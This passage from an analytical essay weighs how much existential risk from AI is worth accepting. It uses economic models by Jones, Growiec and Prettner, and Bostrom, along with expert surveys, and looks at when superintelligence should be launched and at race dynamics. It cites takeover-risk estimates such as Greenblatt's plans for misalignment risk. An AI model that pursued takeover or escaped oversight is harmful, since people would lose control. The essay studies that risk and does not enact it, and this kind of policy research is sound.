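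The result reverses if AI also halves the death rate. The same change in discounting then raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%. The 91% is an unreliable guide to policy because Jones holds the birth rate constant. Fewer deaths therefore make the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting those extra people dominate the calculation. If instead the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the limit is 50%.

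Growiec and Prettner's results show a similar split. With *γ* at 1, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the limit from 45% to 69%, which fits their statement that a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk. With *γ* at 1.5, their preferred case, the same cut lowers the limit from 0.28% to 0.22%. Concern for the future can therefore support accepting either more risk or less, even before considering whether a delay would make AI safer.

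### Who takes the risk and who gets the gain

The planner in these models decides for everyone, but people's interests differ. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the small model with *γ* at 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would accept a 26% risk to have ten times as much. Someone with five times the average would accept less than 3%.

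The same formula gives an absurd result for very poor people. It assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly consider their lives worth living. The model describes middle-income Americans reasonably well, but it needs a different scale to apply to the whole world.

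It also matters how widely people share the benefits. If AI multiplies half the population's consumption by 20 and leaves the other half's unchanged, average consumption rises more than tenfold, but average logarithmic utility rises by only 1.5 units. Developing AI would then only break even under the 2016 medians and would not be worth the risk under the 2023 means. The half that gains nothing would still face the same extinction risk as everyone else.

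Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision. They think these leaders are probably unusually tolerant of existential risk and may also feel that competition forces them to gamble. A leader with logarithmic utility of wealth might accept a 30% risk on behalf of people who would accept 5%.

The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten. Each individual faces the same danger either way, but Jones notes that many people regard extinction as worse. Growiec and Prettner explain this view in evolutionary terms, since a family or species can recover from scattered deaths by having children but not from losing everyone at once. Anyone who shares this view would assign extinction a loss of more than 6 units. At 8 units, the expected loss under the 2023 means would rise to 0.72, which is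 high enough to reject the gamble.

### Whether averages of opinion belong in the formula

Putting the mean probabilities from the table into the rule gives the same result as calculating each respondent's net benefit and averaging, because the expected gain and loss are both simple multiples of the probabilities. Using medians can give a different result, since the median probabilities of the two outcomes can come from different people. Three invented respondents show how misleading medians can be.

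| | *q* | *d* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 30% | 20% | Reject |
| Dev | 20% | 5% | Accept |
| Emil | 5% | 4% | Reject |

The three respondents' medians are 20% and 5%, the same as in 2016, so the gamble is acceptable under the rule, but two of the three would reject it.

Means also have a drawback, because a few very worried or careless respondents can decide the result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* expresses similar uncertainty about how best to combine researchers' forecasts of dates. No average can correct a bias that most respondents share. A planner who thinks AI researchers are too hopeful, or have never considered the question carefully, should adjust the researchers' probabilities before using them.

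In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones cites the researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10% as a sign that experts take the danger seriously, but instead assumes a risk of 1%. The calculation doesn't need a probability of a good outcome, so it is much less sensitive to how surveys ask about the two extremes.

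With a life valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, even if future generations are given no weight. If the original risk is 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3%.

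Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up far more. Even with *γ* at 1, it would sacrifice 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Such a sacrifice is bearable only because they assume growth of 30% a year, which would return people to today's level of consumption in about seven years.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money could do little to reduce it.

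## What the forecasts say about the speed of development

Whether someone wants companies to build AI faster or slower depends partly on whether they think a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, not just on how high they think the risk is. Suppose Farah believes the risk is 30% whenever powerful AI arrives. She may still want companies to build it faster, since she thinks a year's delay would make nobody safer. Gil believes the risk is 3% now but would be 1.5% after another year of safety research, so he has more reason to want a delay, even though he thinks extinction is much less likely than Farah does.

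A total probability therefore can't settle how fast to go. The choice depends on how much a change of speed would change the probability of each extreme, and on what people would miss while they waited. If *q* is the upside tail and *d* the downside tail, a delay is worthwhile when

(fall in *d*) × (loss from extinction) + (rise in *q*) × (gain from an extremely good outcome) > benefits missed by waiting

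A delay could lower *q*, for example if a temporary pause became a permanent ban. Surveys and tournaments have produced many estimates of *d* and some of *q*, but hardly any of how a delay would change them.

### What a year of delay costs people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of people who die each day at 170,000, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all these deaths, then during a year's delay about 0.75% of people would die who could have been saved. Among people alive now, the delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. The exact figure is slightly lower, because AI can save those people only if it doesn't kill everyone. If the risk is 10%, the figure is 0.68 points.

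The result also depends on how much life AI would add. Bostrom assumes that it could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. Less ambitious assumptions need a more general formula:

break-even cut in risk = yearly death rate × *B* / *V*

Here *B* is the expected number of years AI would give someone about to die, and *V* is the average number of years people have left if humanity survives.

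| What AI does if it doesn't kill everyone | *B* | *V* | Break-even cut for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone 1,400 years | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0.75 points |
| Has a 1-in-4 chance of doing so | 350 | 380 | 0.69 points |
| Has a 1-in-100 chance of doing so | 14 | 54 | 0.20 points |
| Gives everyone ten extra years | 10 | 50 | 0.15 points |

A lower chance of very long lives barely changes the break-even point until that chance becomes tiny. Extinction would take the chance away from everyone, while a year's delay would take it only from those who die during that year, so both losses shrink together. A smaller benefit changes the break-even point much more. If people gained only ten extra years, roughly what FRI's median expert expected rapid progress to add to US life expectancy by 2100, a delay would need to add only a fifth as much safety to break even. The size of the good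 outcome can therefore matter more to this argument than its probability, and a survey that asks only how likely an "extremely good" outcome is doesn't measure its size.

A delay would also deprive people of better AI for everyday use. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much the average American chatbot user would need to be paid to give up AI. For 2030, if progress is rapid, the median forecast was $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, as in Jones's models, $18,000 is equivalent to about 0.18 percentage points of risk of death. The cost of a year's delay would be lower, since users would keep the AI they already have, and forecasters expected a few heavy users to raise the average.

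### Counting people who would live later

The break-even cut in extinction risk is far smaller for anyone who counts future generations. In the earlier paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concludes that safety should come before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay.

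On that view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.75 points if only people alive today count. An intermediate position is to count the eight billion people now alive and everyone born in the next thousand years. At about 130 million births a year, that makes 138 billion people. A year's delay would still mean losing 62 million lives, or 0.045% of the total, so it would need to cut the risk by about 0.045 points.

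Bostrom already wrote in the 2003 paper that someone concerned with existing people must weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. In the 2026 paper he works out that case and leaves future generations aside, so the difference between the papers is not simply a change of mind.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In the simplest version of the 2026 model, the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, and launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. The more useful version allows a delay, during which safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. Launching is best once the risk has fallen to

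*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *k* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% and *m*₁ at about 0.07%. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *k* is about 10.5% and the launch point is a risk of 19%. The table gives the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
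|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10%, with a death rate of 0.75% | Launch now | 11 years | 20 years | 25 years |

The last row, which is not Bostrom's, repeats the 10% row with the share of people who actually die each year. Bostrom chose 2.5% because that yearly risk, if constant, gives people 40 more years on average. But most deaths occur in old age, so far fewer than 2.5% of people will die in the next year. People in the model die more than three times as fast during the wait as people do in reality, which greatly overstates the harm of waiting. At a starting risk of 20%, correcting this lengthens the best delay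 from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is probably a little shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

In Bostrom's model, if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best delay before launch at a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once.

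The paper's best-known recommendation, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to build the dangerous system quickly and then pause before launching it. The recommendation comes from a two-phase model. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with the work. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If developers would by default finish the system in five years but could build it at once, they should build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

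In another version, the developer doesn't know the starting risk and uses safety tests to help decide the launch date. In one case, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. That benefit disappears if competition or politics prevents developers from acting on a failed test.

### Objections to the model

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want, for example, their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait while concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and that he doesn't think only the interests of existing people matter.

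Oliver Habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The arithmetic supports him. For someone with 40 years left who values every year equally, a 1-in-100 chance of living 1,400 years would justify a 25% risk of extinction. Few people would want their great-grandparents to have taken that bet. Bostrom answered that governments also care much more about present citizens than about people who might live in future ages. That is true, but caring less about future people is very different from giving them no weight.

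The commenter cousin_it pointed out that the model leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would favour waiting if a delay made them less likely, but moving faster if a delay gave a would-be dictator time to take control.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom thinks most people would reject building superintelligence if it carried a 20% risk of extinction, or even a 1% risk. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds it. His guess about public opinion is plausible, though he cites no survey. A survey could test it if it described the benefits as fully as the danger.

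### Which speed AI researchers prefer

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues asked researchers how fast AI would have to advance over the following five years for the researchers to feel "most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
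| Much faster | 16% |

Among the researchers surveyed, 39% preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower. This question comes closest to asking directly how speed affects both extremes, because respondents had to weigh the dangers of haste against the benefits of getting AI sooner. Most of them saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but many evidently didn't think slowing down was the best response. In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, twice the share who wanted slower progress.

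The answers don't show how large an effect people expected. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" might think slower development would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points or by a hundredth of a point. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so someone could prefer slower progress but oppose a law that slowed only one country. "Current speed" meant the speed in October 2023, so people who were content with it then might consider today's pace too fast.

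### Reading LEAP's scenarios as a choice of speed

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The institute writes that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because the scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, not what anyone did to speed it up or slow it down.

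As Alexander notes, a conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. AI might turn out to be easy to build, which would both speed up its development and make it hard to keep away from terrorists. A law that slowed the leading companies wouldn't make AI harder to build, so it might reduce the risk by much less than 8 points.

Even if speed caused the whole gap in risk, whether slowing down is worthwhile would depend on how long a delay separates the two scenarios. If AI in the slow scenario reached the same abilities 20 years later, each year of delay would remove 0.4 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If the average catastrophe killed 28% of humanity, as in the earlier illustration, that would equal about 0.11 points of extinction risk, less than the 0.15 points needed to justify the delay when AI adds ten years to each life. If the delay were only ten years, each year would remove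 the equivalent of 0.22 points, and slowing down would be worthwhile. Someone who accepts all of LEAP's forecasts could therefore favor slowing down or not, depending on how long they expect the delay to be.

### How advocates use the numbers

Most arguments for slowing down start from a high probability of catastrophe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI because they consider disaster almost certain. Near-certain catastrophe is a strong argument against launching now, whatever the benefits. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their full case therefore also depends on the probability of a good outcome after that delay, which an estimate of the risk today doesn't provide.

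Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, comes closer to estimating the value of extra time. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate closely and allow ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. About 7.5% of people now alive would die of ordinary causes in ten years, so the slower plan looks far better even for people alive today. But that plan also includes international cooperation and much more spending on safety, so it is unclear from his two figures how much of the 68-point difference comes from time alone. Both figures also cover only the risk of a bad outcome, not the chance of a good one.

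Arguments for speed usually describe the benefits in more detail than their probability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade, which estimates the size of the benefit but not how likely it is. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses risks at length, but in Haggstrom's account he still insists on pushing ahead with more capable AI. The essay ends with "We have no time to lose", which could be a call to build faster or, since it follows a passage about humanity's ability to meet a hard challenge, a call to deal with the risks quickly. Haggstrom objects that in this ending Amodei seems to see himself as a kind of superhero who might launch superintelligence without asking everyone else for consent.

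Bostrom states probabilities of doom from 1% to 99%, but treats every launch that avoids it as a success. ESPAI's respondents in 2023, by contrast, gave an average of 68% to outcomes between the two extremes. Bostrom's treatment favours an early launch, and his assumption of 1,400-year lives favours it even more. Someone who accepts the far smaller gain that FRI's median expert forecast can't also use Bostrom's estimate of the loss from a delay.

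### Competition, and whether waiting buys safety

The best argument against slowing down is that a delay might not make AI any safer. If researchers can learn little about controlling superintelligence until they have a system close to it, an early pause would lead to deaths and achieve almost nothing. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could increase the danger. Work might move to less careful companies or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.

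Competition can make a safety measure increase risk. In an invented example, a careful developer and a careless one are racing to build superintelligence, and an extra year of safety work would cut either developer's risk of causing extinction by two percentage points.

| | Risk if the careful developer wins | Risk if the careless developer wins | Chance that the careless developer wins | Overall risk |
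|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 5% | 15% | 20% | 7% |
| Only the careful developer waits | 3% | 15% | 50% | 9% |
| Both wait | 3% | 13% | 20% | 5% |

The overall risk rises by two points if only the careful developer waits, but falls by two points if both wait, well over the 0.75 points needed to justify a year's delay for people alive today. In this example, competition is a reason for developers to slow down together, although advocates of speed often cite it as a reason not to slow down. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

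FRI's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released them. Restricting a release is much easier than slowing development, since the company can continue its research in the meantime.

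The best reply to people who want to go faster is that their own calculations often favour waiting. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is more than nine years if the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year, even though the model uses a death rate that is far too high and gives no weight to future generations. Racing to build the system and pausing just before its release also requires developers to stop when the pressure to continue is greatest. In the two-phase example with a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause that long and stay in front unless they paused too.
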